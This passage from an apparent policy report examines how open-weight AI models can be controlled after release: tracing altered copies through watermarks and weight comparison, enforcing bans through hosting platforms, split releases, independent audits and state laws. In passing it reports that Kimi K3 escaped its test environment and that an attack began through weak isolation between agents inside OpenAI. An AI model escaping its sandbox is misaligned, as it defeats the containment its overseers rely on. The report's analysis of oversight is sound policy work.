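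The start-up says its product helps defenders, who need to reproduce what attackers do. SC Media reports that some security firms find such models valuable for advanced testing, while others prefer to adapt existing models themselves. Customers can set their own rules for the service's filter, and the company is working on ways to prevent violence, but the service launched without robust identity checks.

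Selling the altered model as a hosted service makes it both easier to misuse and easier to regulate. Tom's Hardware notes that running an altered GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes an enormous amount of computing power, more than most private users have. The start-up's customers need only a web browser. But because the start-up controls the accounts and servers, it could keep logs, check identities and block requests, and a government could order it to do so. These controls would not cover someone who runs a copy on their own hardware.

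### Tracing where a copy came from

A download site must recognise a dangerous model and its altered versions before it can remove them. Uploaders may rename them or not say where they came from. Casper and colleagues describe two main ways to trace them.

Developers can watermark a model by hiding a recognisable mark in it. Some marks appear in the text the model writes, but they depend on software that a user can switch off. Others are part of the weights, either as faint patterns in the numbers or as an unusual response to a secret prompt, and are harder to remove. However, common changes such as fine-tuning, compressing the model or merging it with another can make current text watermarks undetectable. Marks in the weights may also fail if someone trains a new model on the original's answers.

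Heritage inference compares the weights of two models to see whether one probably came from the other. It needs no hidden mark, so it also works on models that are already public. One comparison takes little compute, but building a full family tree means comparing every pair of models. There are n(n − 1) / 2 pairs among *n* models, so the 6,000 altered models alone would need about 18 million comparisons.

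Enforcing a ban alone is easier, because the site only has to compare each new upload with the withdrawn models, not with everything it hosts. With 3,000 uploads a day and 20 withdrawn models, that is 60,000 comparisons a day.

Even a good test would produce many false alarms. Suppose ten of those 3,000 uploads come from a withdrawn model. The test catches nine of them but also wrongly flags 1% of the others, which is about 30. Staff then have about 39 models to check, fewer than a quarter of which come from the withdrawn model. That is manageable if a person checks each case, but a site that automatically deleted every flagged model would remove about 30 permitted ones.

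Casper and colleagues say existing comparison methods don't handle models with several parents, and that someone who hides a model's origin may defeat them. Tracing therefore probably works best when no one has tried to hide the model's origin. It could still help a hospital find out whether a model it downloaded is an altered copy, or help investigators work out which release an attacker used, but neither use would reveal who is running a private copy.

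### Hosting platforms as a point of control

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that governments should ban open-weight models that fail a safety assessment, and could enforce the ban through hosting companies. Most people download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run large models on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. All of these companies are subject to American law. He accepts that some people would still get the banned models, but thinks ordinary companies and users wouldn't want to use illicit sources.

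The technology reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, argues instead that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop legitimate American companies and researchers from using a model while criminals abroad could still download it.

MacCarthy compares this with gun control, which he says has made people safer although some criminals still get guns. But unlike a gun, a file can be copied without limit at almost no cost. His comparison with copyright infringement is closer but less encouraging, since the law hasn't stopped people sharing films. He also points out that fine-tuning or distillation can remove closed models' safety features, but a provider that offers fine-tuning can watch for attempts to do this and close the accounts responsible.

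How much cloud companies can limit misuse of an open-weight model depends partly on the model's size. A small model runs on a cheap laptop, so a rule for cloud companies would hardly affect someone who already has a copy. A model with trillions of weights needs expensive hardware, so many people who wanted to misuse it would have to rent servers. That gives cloud companies a chance to identify them or refuse service, but the chance shrinks as hardware improves and people make smaller versions of the model.

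Download sites already have their own rules but can struggle to enforce them. A developer's licence that forbids certain uses might help, because a site could then remove a copy for breaking it. Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5.3*, offers that model under its own licence. But a licence has no effect on someone who is willing to ignore it and can't be found.

Stricter hosting rules also have drawbacks. If cloud companies had to inspect everything their customers did with open models, a hospital that rents servers would lose much of the privacy that made an open model attractive. Checking who rents very large amounts of computing power would be less intrusive than reading every request, but it would detect less.

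A developer could instead publish only part of a model and keep the rest on its own servers. Users would need the developer's part for every answer, so the developer could still cut them off. Casper and colleagues describe such split releases as a possible step before full publication. Split models run more slowly because the two parts have to keep exchanging data, and researchers don't yet know how easily an attacker could rebuild the missing part. While the developer holds that part back, a split release is a form of closed control and offers some of the same protection.

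### Proposals and laws on auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, is the most developed audit proposal in these sources. Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI, published it in January alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. The paper defines auditing as rigorous checking of a developer's safety and security claims by a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information, which this report classes as the third level of access.

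The paper sets out four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can support. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of a system. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) compares it to the outside testing that AI companies already arrange, with some third-party tests but limited access. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. Level 4 uses continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that Level 4 is meant to provide assurance strong enough for an international treaty.

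They would also have auditors examine how a company uses models internally, protects its information and makes decisions about safety. The Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI, not with a customer, so an auditor who looked only at released products could easily have missed the weak isolation between the agents.

If an open-weight developer were audited to a high assurance level, the public would learn more about how the company trained the model and decided to release it. Continuous checking could also show whether the company kept its promises about the next model, but it would not cover what other people do with copies of the current one.

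There may also be too few auditors. According to The Decoder, AVERI had raised $7.5 million by its launch and wanted $13 million to pay for 14 staff. Some of the money came from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage takes this as a sign that insiders want more accountability, though an independent institute also has to manage such connections to the industry.

MacCarthy wrote in August that the US government's voluntary review of AI models apparently excludes open-weight ones. He thinks this is a mistake, because unaltered open models can also misbehave in ordinary use. Cybersecurity researchers said, for instance, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped its test environment. An audit of the original model is useful against this danger, since most businesses will run the model more or less as released.

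Illinois's SB 315 deals with audits of AI developers. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report auditors' misconduct. Registering auditors could make audits more trustworthy, but it doesn't by itself require anyone to be audited.

Whether an audit duty applies to an open-weight developer depends on how the law defines the companies it covers. A definition based on the computing power used in training, or on a company's revenue, could cover a large developer whether or not it publishes its weights. A definition based on offering a hosted service could miss a developer that only publishes files. Either definition might miss the start-up that altered GLM-5.3 without needing to train a large model from scratch. A state would also struggle to enforce its law against a foreign developer that does no business there.

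### How to test whether audits and hosting rules are enough

A trial with a harmless model could show how much control these measures recover. A developer would publish a model with one unusual skill, such as writing in an invented code, and let people download and alter it for thirty days. It would then announce that it was withdrawing the model. Download sites would try to remove every copy, including altered ones, and cloud companies would try to stop customers from running them.

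Twenty testers who had not downloaded the model would then try to get a copy and make it write in the code. Another twenty would try to regain access to a hosted model after a ban. If 15 of the first group succeeded within a week but only eight of the second did, hosting rules would be much less effective than closed control. Similar results would suggest that the rules work about as well, at least against people who don't already have a copy.

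A third group of testers would have kept a copy of the model from the first thirty days. Nobody can take that copy back, so the trial would measure whether the testers could still run it, how much that cost and whether a cloud company noticed. The trial should include both a model that fits on a laptop and one that needs a rented data centre, because the rules might work for the larger model but fail completely for the smaller one.

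Auditors would also need to measure how much misuse the hosts detect. They could open accounts that imitate attackers, with both hosts of open-weight models and providers of closed ones, and record how many each company finds and how long it takes. If the hosts caught about as many as the closed providers did, and private copies of the most dangerous models were too expensive for almost anyone to run, audits and hosting rules together would provide most of the control over misuse. If the testers with old copies could keep using them cheaply and undetected, the developer would still have to prevent the worst misuse before publishing the weights.
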